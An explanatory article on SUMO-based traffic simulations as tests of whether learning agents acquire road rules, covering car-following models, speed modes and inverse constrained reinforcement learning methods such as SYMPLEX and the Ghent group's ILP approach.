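# Simulated traffic as a test of whether agents learn rules: what SUMO-based experiments show about safety

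## Norms, learning agents and how SUMO moves a car

Researchers often use simulated road traffic to test whether an artificial agent (a program that chooses its own actions) can learn rules. In a typical experiment, the agent drives one car, called the ego vehicle, through a simulated road network filled with other cars, called background traffic. The researchers record whether the agent follows the rules of the road. Many of these experiments run on SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a free traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. The definition of a rule and the actions the simulator allows a car to take both affect what these experiments can show about an agent.

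### Three road rules

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent can break it. A driver who stays in lane may be following a norm, but a tram that stays on its rails is not, because it cannot steer off them.

Stopping at a red light is a simple kind of norm, a law that applies to everyone and is enforced with fines. Keeping to one side of the road is basically a convention. The British and the Japanese drive on the left, Germans and Americans on the right, and neither side is better. Each driver has good reason to use the side that everyone else uses. The convention is also law, but drivers would still follow it if the law were repealed.

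The rule against crossing a solid line is different again, because it has exceptions. A driver must not cross the line unless a fallen tree or a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and even then oncoming traffic goes first. A norm that gives way to an exception or to a stronger norm is defeasible. Many road rules are defeasible, including the rule about red lights. A police officer can wave traffic through, and some German junctions allow a right turn on red. Krajzewicz, Hertkorn and colleagues were already adding the right-turn exception to SUMO's right-of-way rules when they wrote *SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility)*, an early description of the simulator. A program that stops at every red light and then waits forever behind a fallen tree has learned the prohibitions but not their exceptions.

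### One car at a junction

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For a car approaching a junction, the state is the situation at one moment, such as being 30 metres from the stop line and travelling at 10 metres per second while the light is red. The actions are what the car can do next, such as brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action, here minus one for every second until the car has cleared the junction. The policy determines what the car does in each state. Training starts with a more or less random policy, adds up the reward over many drives, and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher totals.

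Nothing in this set-up refers to the law. Suppose the red phase has another 20 seconds to run. Driving straight through takes four seconds and scores −4, while waiting and then pulling away takes about 25 seconds and scores −25. With no cross traffic, the best policy is to run the light. Adding a penalty for crossing on red would change that only if the penalty were more than 21 points.

A real reward function can encode a road rule in the same way. Rezaee, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in SUMO on a straight road with three lanes. The state held the car's lane and speed, plus the distance and relative speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones. The part of the program that chose lanes could keep the lane, move left or move right. It earned 1 point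 for each step in which the car exceeded a speed threshold and lost 5 points for each change to the left. The threshold was higher in the left lanes, so a moderate speed that earned nothing on the left could still earn a point on the right. These rewards favoured keeping right without an explicit instruction to do so.

### How an agent can come to follow a norm

A programmer can write a norm directly into the software, or the agent can learn it from penalties, demonstrations or interaction with other agents, which is called norm learning.

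When an experiment uses penalties, the designer states the norm as a constraint, which marks some actions in some situations as forbidden or penalised, and subtracts points for each breach. The designer therefore has to know the rule beforehand and be able to write it down, including its exceptions. Such an experiment tests whether the agent keeps a given rule when doing so means giving up reward, not whether it could have discovered the rule.

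Demonstrations record the situations and actions of a driver who the researchers assume follows the rules. One group has used them to teach an agent to stay on the road and wait for a green light. This method doesn't require anyone to write the rules down in advance, but a recording shows what the driver did without showing why. A driver who never crossed the solid line may have been obeying a rule or may have had no reason to cross.

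Agents can learn a norm by interacting, without a stated rule or another driver to imitate. Two cars that meet on a narrow road block each other if one keeps to its left and the other to its right, and both lose time. If enough cars meet often enough and adjust to what happened last time, they can settle on one side even though none started with a preference for it. This is a plausible origin for a convention, but a much less plausible one for a rule that protects someone who has no influence on the outcome, such as a pedestrian whom the cars' rewards leave out.

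Traffic suits all of these experiments for several reasons. Its rules are public, so a reader can judge whether the experimenters have stated them correctly. The simulator stores speed, position and the colour of each light at every moment, so a short program can detect a violation. Breaking a rule often benefits the driver, as the red-light example shows, and an agent that obeys despite this has demonstrated more than one that had nothing to gain. Traffic also has both written rules and unwritten ones, such as pausing to let a waiting driver out of a side street. Rezaee and colleagues describe driving as a continuous control task that signs and rules keep interrupting, and they list lane markings, speed limits, fire-engine sirens and other drivers' turn signals among the interruptions.

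An agent can crash thousands of times in SUMO while it learns without hurting anyone. According to the simulator's *Safety* documentation page, when two vehicles collide, SUMO by default moves the rear one to the next stretch of its route and continues the run.

### Where SUMO comes from and how it runs

The German Aerospace Center began SUMO in Berlin with the Centre for Applied Informatics in Cologne. Eclipse SUMO's *Simulation of Urban MObility* dates the start of the work to 2001 and the first open-source release to 2002. The developers gave the program away because many of the existing free traffic simulators had been written by students for a thesis and then left unmaintained, and because models that ran on different simulators were almost impossible to compare. They also hoped that other institutions would help. Early on, SUMO supplied traffic forecasts to the authorities in Cologne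 during the Pope's visit in 2005 and the football World Cup in 2006.

A city that wants to forecast congestion needs thousands of simulated cars that behave sensibly without supervision, so SUMO's developers put much effort into keeping them from running red lights or driving into each other.

SUMO simulates each vehicle individually and advances time in steps. The default step is one second, and SUMO's *Basic Definition* gives the permitted range as 0.001 to 1 second. In each step, SUMO calculates every vehicle's new speed from the state of the traffic at the end of the previous step, then updates the vehicle's position. Each vehicle therefore has a reaction time of at least one step.

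SUMO can turn speeds into positions in two ways. The default, the Euler update, treats a vehicle's new speed as constant throughout the step, while the ballistic update treats its acceleration as constant. In SUMO's own example, a car drops from 4.5 metres per second to zero in a one-second step. It stops on the spot under the Euler update but rolls another 2.25 metres under the ballistic update.

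An outside program can read and control a running SUMO simulation through an interface called TraCI, which exchanges messages with SUMO over a network socket. SUMO's *Introduction to TraCI* lists traffic lights, lanes and routes, as well as vehicles, among the things the program can alter. In reinforcement learning, the learning program repeatedly reads the state, sends an action such as a target speed, tells SUMO to advance one step, and works out the reward from what happened. Rezaee and colleagues wrote a wrapper that lets standard learning software use SUMO in this way.

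According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State*, the position and speed that a program reads during a step are from the previous step, which can mislead researchers. A speed sent by the program replaces the one SUMO would have calculated, subject to safety checks. A position sent with the moveToXY command overrides the calculated position altogether.

### The safe speed

When no outside program interferes, SUMO sets each vehicle's speed with a car-following model, a formula that uses the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. The default model goes back to Stefan Krauß's 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne. It lets each car drive as fast as it can while still being able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes.

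Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, derive the safe speed from a condition that many people learn at driving school. The follower's braking distance, plus the distance it covers before it starts to brake, must not exceed the leader's braking distance plus the gap between them. Krauß simplified the condition to this formula:

v_safe = v_l + (g − v_l·τ) / ((v_l + v_f)/(2b) + τ)

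Here v_l is the leader's speed, v_f the follower's speed, g the gap, τ (tau) the time headway the driver wants to keep, and b the braking deceleration. The term g − v_l·τ is the spare gap, the distance left after subtracting what a car travels in time τ at the leader's speed. The denominator is the time a car takes to brake to a halt from the average of the two speeds, plus the headway. The follower may exceed the leader's speed by the spare gap divided by that total time.

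For example, a leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and a follower at 14, with a gap of 20 metres, a headway of one second and a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. The spare gap is 20 − 10 = 10 metres. The braking time is 24/9, or about 2.67 seconds, and adding the headway gives 3.67 seconds. Ten divided by 3.67 is about 2.7. Adding that to the leader's speed gives a safe speed of about 12.7 metres per second, so the follower has to slow down. If the gap were only 10 metres, the spare gap would be zero and the safe speed would equal the leader's.

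The model then takes the lowest of the safe speed, the vehicle's maximum speed, and the speed the vehicle could reach at full acceleration. It subtracts a random amount from that to represent imperfect driving. How closely the result resembles human driving has to be measured.

SUMO's current default model applies the same idea but calculates the safe speed differently. Solving the driving-school condition exactly gives a formula with a square root, which yields 12.8 metres per second in the example. Krauß simplified the formula to avoid the square root, which was slow to compute in the 1990s. The default model now calculates braking distances step by step, matching how the simulated cars move. With one-second steps, a leader braking from 10 metres per second slows to 5.5, then 1, then zero, and covers 6.5 metres. With the gap added, the follower has 26.5 metres in which to stop. A follower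 travelling at 13.3 metres per second uses all of that distance, covering 13.3 metres before it reacts, then 8.8 and 4.3 while it brakes. The default model therefore allows about 13.3 metres per second, compared with 12.7 under the textbook formula.

SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* lists two departures from the original model. The first adjusts the safe-speed formula for the ballistic update, under which the original model would produce collisions. Erdmann and Wagner report that the square-root version could also produce them under the Euler update. The second departure applies when the follower can brake harder than the leader. The original condition still guarantees that the follower ends up behind the leader, but the two can collide before they come to a halt. To avoid this, SUMO has the follower assume that the leader brakes as hard as the follower does.

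The gap in these formulas is also smaller than the distance between bumpers, because SUMO first subtracts a minimum gap, 2.5 metres by default, according to an answer on Eclipse SUMO's mailing list. The 20 metres in the example therefore correspond to 22.5 metres of road.

SUMO also offers the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used alternative by Martin Treiber. It calculates an acceleration that shrinks smoothly as the car nears its desired speed or closes in on the car ahead. According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*, the limit on normal braking is hard in the default Krauss model and less strict in the Intelligent Driver Model.

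Krauß's proof that cars do not crash covers only traffic that starts in a safe state, with a time step no longer than the headway. Researchers can produce rear-end collisions in the default model by setting a headway shorter than the time step, adding errors to what drivers perceive, or making a car appear to brake less sharply than it does. Erdmann and Wagner concede that a crash-free model is a "show-stopper" for anyone studying safety, and that turning these settings into a proper safety model would take considerable work.

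### Rules that SUMO enforces itself

Besides keeping its distance, a SUMO car follows other rules without any learning. Its safe speed calculation accounts for right of way at junctions, and the car brakes hard if necessary to avoid crossing on red. Release notes from SUMO (2014) also list German overtaking law as the default, with an option to switch it off.

Lanes are built even more deeply into SUMO. Ordinary SUMO cars travel along the centre of a lane, and a lane change moves them from one centre line to another. An optional extension, the sublane model, allows positions in between and more gradual changes. To simulate traffic without lanes, Troullinos (2022) had to modify SUMO's own code. An outside program can move a car off the road only by using moveToXY with a particular flag. Without the flag, SUMO moves the car to the closest suitable stretch of road, and the command fails with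 an error if there is none within 100 metres. With the flag, SUMO puts the car exactly where the program specifies, and a car placed off the network stands still until another command brings it back.

For a car under TraCI control, one number called the speed mode governs most of the other checks. Each check has its own binary digit, and the total selects a combination. SUMO's documentation gives these examples:

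| Speed mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| 31 (default) | All checks on: safe speed, limits on acceleration and braking, right of way, red lights, speed limit |
| 55 | The car ignores right of way but still brakes for red |
| 7 | The car can run a red light, but still respects vehicles already inside the junction |
| 39 | The car can run a red light even when other vehicles occupy the junction |
| 96 | All checks off |

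To make a car run a red light, the program must also send it a speed. A similar number, the lane-change mode, determines whether a car told to change lanes respects the braking distances of others, merely avoids an immediate collision, or does neither. SUMO already had rules for junctions when it added the digits that let a car ignore right of way or cross on red, an addition recorded in its *Changes from Version 0.19.0 to Version 0.20.0*.

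Researchers can also loosen the rules for background traffic without TraCI. One setting makes a type of vehicle cross on red if the light changed less than a given number of seconds ago, and another sets the probability that a driver ignores a vehicle with right of way. The documentation's sample ambulance has two hand-set parameters that make stopping at red a defeasible norm (a rule with exceptions). They let it pass a light that has been red for up to 300 seconds, at no more than 5.56 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour).

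Speed limits are an exception because SUMO's own drivers often break them. SUMO gives each car a multiplier for the limit, and by default about 95 per cent of passenger cars aim for between 80 and 120 per cent of it. The distribution centres on the limit, so roughly half of the cars would speed on an empty road. Before version 1.0.0, the default spread was zero and cars drove at exactly the limit. An agent that learned its speeds from the traffic around it would therefore learn different speeds before and after that change.

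An agent can learn a rule only where the environment lets it break the rule. Suppose a learning agent in the default speed mode approaches a red light and commands full speed. SUMO brakes the car anyway, so a policy that always commands full speed produces the same stop as one that brakes for red. Unless the reward depends on the command itself, both policies also earn the same reward, and training cannot distinguish them. The car will stop at every red light because SUMO makes it stop, whether or not the agent has learned the rule. The same applies to distance. An agent that commands 14 metres per second in the worked example gets at most 13.3, so it never learns what would have happened at 14.

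Some studies give the agent no opportunity to break a road rule. In *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for routing automated cars through 29 real road networks, the agent only picks one of several precomputed routes before departure, and SUMO drives the car. This design is sensible for studying congestion, but the agents' scores cannot provide evidence about whether they would obey red lights or right-of-way rules.

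The setup used by Rezaee and colleagues falls somewhere in between. Their car can move sideways within and between lanes, but while its task is to keep its lane, the program reports the strips of road beyond the lane as blocked, and entering one has the effect of a collision. The agent can therefore leave its lane and learn from the consequences, but the signal it receives doesn't distinguish a painted line from a wall. A driver who needs to get around a fallen tree has to know the difference.

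SUMO must also detect the breach. By default, it counts a collision whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below the minimum gap, even if the bumpers never touch. But it checks for overlapping vehicles inside junctions only if the researcher switches on the option collision.check-junctions. Without that option, a car in speed mode 39 can run a red light and pass through another car in the junction without SUMO counting a collision.

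## Learning to stay on the road and wait for green from expert drives

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers rules from the shortcuts that drivers don't take in demonstrations. The researchers know where each driver was heading and what counts as a good journey, such as a short one, but not which actions the rules forbid. If many drivers pass up a quick route across the grass, a rule against driving on grass is a likely explanation.

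### How a missing shortcut reveals a rule

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) expresses this reasoning mathematically. It starts with a "nominal model", which contains the goal and the reward but not the rules. A nominal model of a car might allow speeds of up to 500 kilometres per hour on a road with a limit of 100. A constraint removes certain state-action pairs from the model, and the task is to find the constraints that make the recorded drives most probable.

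Scobee and Sastry assume that drivers favour paths with a high reward but do not always pick the best one. The probability of a permitted path ξ (xi) is then

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. A forbidden path has probability zero and drops out of Z, so every remaining path becomes more probable. The formula is exact only when each action has a single certain outcome.

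Suppose a car can reach its goal in three ways. Cutting across the grass earns −1, the direct road −2 and a longer road −3. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. With no constraints, the model predicts that drivers will choose each route in proportion to its exponential, so 67 per cent will cut across the grass, 24 per cent will take the direct road and 9 per cent will take the longer road. Suppose also that ten experts all take the direct road.

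| Constraint added | Probability removed | New probability of the direct road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% |
| No driving on the grass | 67% | 73% |
| No driving on the longer road | 9% | 27% |
| Both | 76% | 100% |

Banning the grass makes the ten drives about 57,000 times as probable, compared with only 2.6 times for banning the longer road. The best single constraint removes the most probability without excluding any path an expert took.

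The last row of the table is a problem because banning both routes fits the recordings perfectly, even though the longer road is legal. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends this way, by banning everything the experts did not do. They considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints or penalising large sets of constraints, but settled on adding one small constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improved the fit too little. This shortcut guarantees that, after any number of rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

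The stopping rule does not always keep the program from banning a legal route. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this example is the negative logarithm of the direct road's probability. The divergence falls from 1.41 to 0.31 when the program bans the grass, and to zero when it also bans the longer road. In their experiments they accepted any constraint that improved the fit by more than 0.1, so with that threshold the program would ban the longer road even though it is legal.

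Recording more drives helps if the experts vary their routes, because a single drive along the longer road rules out a ban on it. Experts who behaved as the formula assumes would take that road 27 per cent of the time, so the chance that none of ten drives used it would be only 4 per cent. But experts who always choose the fastest legal route will never take it, however many drives the researchers record.

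Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It found the constraints that had shaped the paths but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom right corner and nobody would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the method could fit the demonstrations closely while producing many false constraints. Scobee and Sastry then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method located the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three squares outside it.

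All the demonstrations must be free of violations. If one of the ten experts had crossed the grass, the program could not have learned the grass ban. This requirement matters little when the experts are simulated, but human drivers break rules, and Scobee and Sastry left that problem to later work.

### From forbidden actions to readable rules

A long list of forbidden state–action pairs is hard for a person to check and useless at another junction. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2020) extended the approach to large and continuous environments by using a neural network to estimate what is permitted, but a network is even harder to read.

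Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces general logical rules from examples, usually positive examples of what the rules should allow and negative examples of what they should exclude. Expert drives provide the positive examples. Negative examples are scarce on real roads and dangerous to collect, so ICRL infers them.

Mattijs Baert, Sam Leroux and Pieter Simoens of Ghent University combined the two techniques in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (2023). Baert included the work as a chapter in his 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*.

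The method runs in rounds. It first computes how a driver who knows the goal but not the rules would behave. It then finds that driver's most probable action that appears in none of the recordings and marks it as forbidden. A program called ILASP searches for logical rules that allow everything the experts did and exclude everything marked so far. These rules usually exclude many other actions too. The method removes all excluded actions from the agent's options and starts the next round.

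The Ghent group built three junctions in SUMO. One had traffic lights, another had one-way streets with priority for cars from the right, and the third combined the two. SUMO's own drivers served as the experts. The learning agent could move in any of the four compass directions or stand still.

At the junction with traffic lights, the method learned 13 rules. One prohibited being off the road, eight prohibited turns that lead off it, such as going north from the western road, and four prohibited entering the junction on red. The other junction produced seven rules, including a requirement to stand still whenever a car is approaching from the right and a ban on driving west. The ban was correct because no street there ran west, but it only describes the layout of that junction. A person reading the list can spot this at once, which would be difficult with a neural network.

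The researchers then gave the rules to a Q-learner, a program that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. They compared it with a Q-learner that had no prior knowledge and with one that had a list of individually forbidden actions but no general rules. The table gives the probability that an agent broke at least one rule, averaged over 400 trained agents.

| Prior knowledge | Traffic lights, in training | Traffic lights, after | Priority to the right, in training | Priority to the right, after |
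|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Individual forbidden actions | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Induced rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The list of individual actions, drawn from the same number of rounds, helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from generalising. The plain Q-learner also had some information about the rules, because each violation carried a penalty of 10 points, while the penalty for distance from the goal was at most 4. But it had to break a rule to learn about it, which the agent with induced rules never had to do.

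Because the method removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, a violation rate of zero shows that the induced rules covered every breach the researchers counted, but not that the agent would obey the rules if it could break them. Inducing the rules also took more computing time than they saved by speeding up training.

For the combined junction, the researchers reused the rules and only redefined the terms by hand, because the roads had different coordinates. A plain Q-learner broke a rule with a probability of 22 per cent in training and 2.4 per cent afterwards. An agent with the rules from both earlier junctions never broke one, even in training. An agent with only the priority-junction rules, which do not mention traffic lights, broke a rule with a probability of 0.4 per cent in training and never afterwards, probably because the penalties taught it the rules it lacked.

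### Rules that nobody was following

Baert describes how the method goes wrong when recordings are scarce. If the light is green in every recorded drive, no expert stops at red, and the method can learn a rule that a car must not be in front of a red light at all. This false rule also prevents the car from running the light, so a test that counted only violations would give it a perfect score. To detect such errors, the Ghent group also counted permitted actions that the rules excluded. That error shrank as the number of recordings grew.

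The researchers counted an action as allowed if it appeared in at least one of a separate set of 10,000 SUMO drives. This standard is reasonable for a small junction where SUMO's drivers try every legal action, and the researchers checked that they did, but it would be a poor standard for a city. Even at the small junction, it measures agreement with SUMO's drivers, who stop at red because SUMO's developers programmed them to.

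A written rule can cover situations missing from the recorded drives. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) models a pedestrian crossing with 384 possible situations for a car, about 81 of which never occur in the drives of compliant drivers. The model evaluates these with the help of one rule from a human expert, so somebody has to know which rule is missing.

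Experts who break the rules cause a different error. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tested this on a simple navigation task outside SUMO, where a rectangular area was off limits. They scored the learned area by dividing its overlap with the true area by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. The score was 0.86 when every drive obeyed the rule, 0.81 when 10 per cent ignored it, 0.67 at 20 per cent and 0.40 at 30 per cent. Baert and colleagues call the method robust up to 20 per cent, which is generous for a score of 0.67. Still, unlike Scobee and Sastry's original method, it tolerates some violations.

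### The SYMPLEX loop

In these experiments the learned rules are absolute, but many road rules have exceptions. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, a short paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, replace absolute bans with penalties. Their system, SYMPLEX, starts with expert drives and a model of the environment without rules, and repeats four steps:

1. A deep Q-learner, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, trains on the current reward.
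2. SYMPLEX finds an action that the learner now considers best but that the experts never took.
3. An ILP system called ACUITY generalises from this action, and from those found earlier, to a logical rule.
4. SYMPLEX adds a penalty to the reward for every action the rule covers, with larger penalties for newer rules, and training resumes.

Without rules, the learner might cut a corner across the grass. The experts never did so, and ACUITY derives the rule "stay on the road" from that one move. Once the learner loses points for leaving the road, it stays on it but may drive straight through a red light. The experts never did that either, so ACUITY can derive the red-light rule in the next round.

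Deane and Ray tested the system in SUMO on these two rules. Translated into English, the road clause makes an action invalid if it takes the car to a position off the road, and the other clause makes an action invalid if it takes the car into a junction while the light is red. The Ghent group's version of the road clause needed a separate rule for each bad combination of road and direction. SYMPLEX can express it in one clause because its vocabulary includes the position that a move leads to.

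The red-light clause depends only on the present moment, but some traffic rules depend on the order of events, such as stopping at a stop sign before driving on. *ILCL* (2025) learns such constraints in temporal logic and gives waiting for a green signal as an example. Its tests covered four tasks with constraints of this type and a physical robot that fits a peg into a shallow hole.

### The pothole

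To test exceptions, Deane and Ray moved to a larger, ten-by-ten grid with a pothole on the road in its northern part. A car that has learned to stay on the road has to leave it to get around the pothole, then return. According to Deane and Ray, SYMPLEX learns a new rule about the pothole without starting from scratch, and the car then breaks the old rule to reach its goal.

They print the new rule as follows:

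`invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), beforePothole(B,C,D), not(go(A,D))`

In English, when the car is at a square before the pothole, every action is invalid except going in direction D. The paper does not define D, but in the red-light clause D is the direction in which the car enters the junction. If D is likewise the direction of the pothole, the only valid action is to drive into it. Deane and Ray say the rule keeps the car out of the pothole, so either D is the direction that takes the car around it or the "not" is a misprint.

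If D is the way around the pothole, the two rules conflict, because the pothole rule excludes every move except the one off the road, and the road rule excludes that one. The car would have no valid action if both rules were absolute bans, but with penalties it can choose the violation with the smaller penalty.

The paper gives no penalty values, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, hitting a pothole loses 5, each move to an off-road square loses 1, and other moves don't affect the score. To get around a pothole one square long, the car makes three off-road moves: sideways off the road, forward beside the hole, and forward again past it. The move back loses nothing because it ends on the road. The detour therefore scores 10 − 3 = 7 and driving through the pothole scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the car takes the detour.

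At 3 points per off-road move, the detour scores only 1, so the car drives through the pothole. The newer rule still has the larger penalty, 5 against 3, as SYMPLEX requires, but the car violates it because the learner adds up penalties along the whole path and the detour incurs the smaller one three times. For the car to take the detour, the pothole penalty must be more than three times the off-road penalty, and a longer hole would need a higher ratio. If the penalties on both routes exceed the 10 points for reaching the goal, the best policy is to stay put.

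### A price is not an exception

A human driver who swerves around a pothole does not become more willing to drive on grass elsewhere. The SYMPLEX car's road rule treats every off-road move the same, with or without a pothole. Suppose, as in the first version of the example, that the car loses half a point for each step and 1 point for each off-road move. A shortcut that saves six steps but includes two off-road moves avoids 3 points in step penalties and adds 2 in off-road penalties, so the car takes it even when there is no pothole.

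The same applies at a red light, even if the designer never penalises waiting, because most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Suppose a goal just beyond the light is worth 10, crossing on red carries a penalty of 5, and rewards are discounted by 10 per cent per step. Crossing at once scores 5, while waiting seven steps for green scores 4.8, so the agent does better by running the light. The Ghent group's Q-learners used a discount of 25 per cent per step, at which a three-step wait would be enough to make running the light the better choice.

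Deane and Ray also describe a better solution. ACUITY is interactive, so a user can reject a proposed rule or add an example that points to an exception. When the system proposes "stay on the road", the user could steer it towards "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead". The penalty for leaving the road could then be very high wherever there is no pothole ahead, and the agent would no longer gain by cutting across the grass. This works only if the user thinks of the exception in time.

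Penalties have an advantage when a rule is false. If the system mistakes a legal but unpopular street for a forbidden one, an absolute ban rules the street out entirely, while a penalty only makes it less attractive. Absolute rules can still be revised. If new recordings show experts leaving the road at a pothole, the Ghent method can start again, and ILASP must then find rules that allow those drives. SYMPLEX offers a way to adapt without repeating the earlier learning.

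SYMPLEX ranks rules only by the order in which it learned them, which is a weak guide to importance. If the car learns to stop at red and later learns to keep out of a bus lane, the bus-lane rule gets the larger penalty, so a car that has to break one of the two runs the red light. The loop may even favour such mistakes, because the learner's earliest violations are those that earn the most reward when there are no rules. The most rewarding offences therefore tend to produce the oldest rules and the smallest penalties. Lawyers also let a later law override an earlier one, but they have other principles, such as the precedence of a constitution over an ordinary statute.

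Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether constraints can be built into a reward function instead of being kept separate. Building a rule into the reward is convenient if the designer wants the car to leave the road at a pothole, but risky if the car must never run a red light, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

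### How much the comparisons establish

The AAMAS paper reports no violation rates, training times or comparisons with other methods. In a fuller paper later the same year, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) keep the same two components, an ILP system for the rules and a deep Q-learner for the policy, and again weight rules by the order in which the system learned them. They report better efficiency and accuracy than existing methods in a simulated traffic domain.

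That comparison is about hard constraints, the type that earlier systems were built for. SYMPLEX differs most from those systems on defeasible norms, which the paper claims to show are useful to learn. Better results on hard constraints are good evidence that the learning loop works, but they don't establish whether the weights produce the right exceptions. Testing that would require several conflicting rules and a known correct answer for each conflict.

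Deane and Ray also describe their approach as the first, to their knowledge, to place equal emphasis on exploration and imitation while inferring defeasible norms in a readable form at a non-trivial scale. The claim depends on the whole combination, because Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues had already proposed a method that learns both hard and soft constraints in their 2021 paper, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. They motivated it with the example of drivers who break the speed limit in an emergency.

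Deane's December 2025 doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, tested the system outside traffic, on the video game Pacman. Its compliance was comparable to that in earlier work where people had written the rules by hand. In a user study, the benefits of the interactive tools carried over to real users. This is encouraging for the idea that people can correct a learned rule, though Pacman has few of the conflicts found on a road.

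Scale remains a concern for ILP in general. *LogiCity* (2024), a simulator of abstract city traffic, had several ILP systems learn from the drives of a rule-following agent. One of them, Popper, ran out of time on some of the tests. Inducing the rules was also the slowest step in the Ghent method, even at a single junction.

### A vocabulary supplied by hand

Before either system learns anything, its designers decide which concepts it can use. The Ghent group wrote the terms for being on a road, being before a junction and having a car on the right, and limited the forms a rule could take. SYMPLEX's clauses refer to roads, junctions, red lights and a square "before" a pothole. The system has to infer from the drives that entering a junction on a red light is invalid, but its designers have already specified that traffic lights matter and what a pothole is.

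A car whose vocabulary includes a term for potholes can learn what to do about them, but it would need a new term for a fallen tree, and the designers would have to foresee the tree. Liu and colleagues give a subtler example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the proper distance between merging cars depends on speed, congestion and weather. A logical rule can express this only if somebody has supplied terms for all three.

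The hand-made vocabulary also helps rules transfer to new maps. Unlike a list of forbidden coordinates, which works in only one town, "stay on the road" applies in any town where someone has defined "road". However, someone has to connect the words to each new map by hand. On a real street, a perception system would have to do that from camera images, so a rule about red lights would be only as reliable as the system's detection of them.

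### The grid and the simulator

Both groups call their environment a SUMO environment, but their agents move differently from ordinary SUMO cars, which follow lanes. In the SYMPLEX clauses, the car moves in a given direction from one pair of coordinates to another, which may be off the road. The Ghent group's agent also moves by compass direction, and the group states that SUMO's drivers generated the expert drives. Deane and Ray do not explain how their grid connects to SUMO's road network. The agent might move on a separate grid while SUMO provides the scene, or a program might place the car at each new position.

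An important benefit of the grid is that an agent can break both norms by driving onto the grass or through a red light, which SUMO's default checks would prevent.

But the grid also removes much of what makes the rules hard to follow. The published clauses contain no speeds or braking distances. The car can stand still at any step, so it can always stop at the line, and "wait for green" means choosing to stand still on the right square. A real driver sometimes sees the light change too late to stop comfortably, and has to judge speed, distance and the car behind.

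## Inferring driving limits from highway recordings

The most important rules on a motorway concern speed and distance, which the grid experiments left out. Recordings of real motorway traffic include both. Unlike the scripted drivers that served as experts in SUMO, the human drivers in these recordings speed, follow too closely and disagree about what is safe.

These habits make it harder to infer rules from what drivers avoid. A method like Scobee and Sastry's has to permit everything the experts did, so if 99 drivers stay under 130 kilometres per hour and one drives at 180, the inferred limit is at least 180. Leaving out the fastest few drivers would lower it, but the result would depend largely on how many the researcher chose to leave out. Disagreement between drivers causes a different problem, because a single limit can't describe both a lorry driver who never exceeds 80 and a sports-car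 driver who cruises at 160.

Human recordings also come with no known rules to check inferred ones against. The Ghent group could compare its induced rules with the ones SUMO's drivers follow, but nobody knows what minimum gap a driver on a real motorway had in mind, or whether the driver had one at all.

### Trained experts among recorded cars

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the driving limits themselves so that they had known correct limits to check the inferred ones against. They built a driving environment, separate from SUMO, from highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. In each run, the agent controls one car in a randomly chosen scenario and has to reach its destination without colliding, leaving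 the road or running out of time. The road layout, the other cars' paths and the starting speed of the agent's car all come from the recordings.

The demonstrations come from trained agents. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent under either a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour) or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars, and penalised it whenever it broke the limit. They then recorded its drives and kept only those without a violation. A method that succeeds on this benchmark has therefore recovered a limit from the driving of a program surrounded by human traffic, not from human driving.

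Both limits are lenient. Liu and colleagues first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the law in most countries. But they report that the recordings come from motorways with no speed limit. In many scenarios the ego vehicle was already travelling faster than 35 metres per second when the agent took control, so the agent had broken the rule before it could act.

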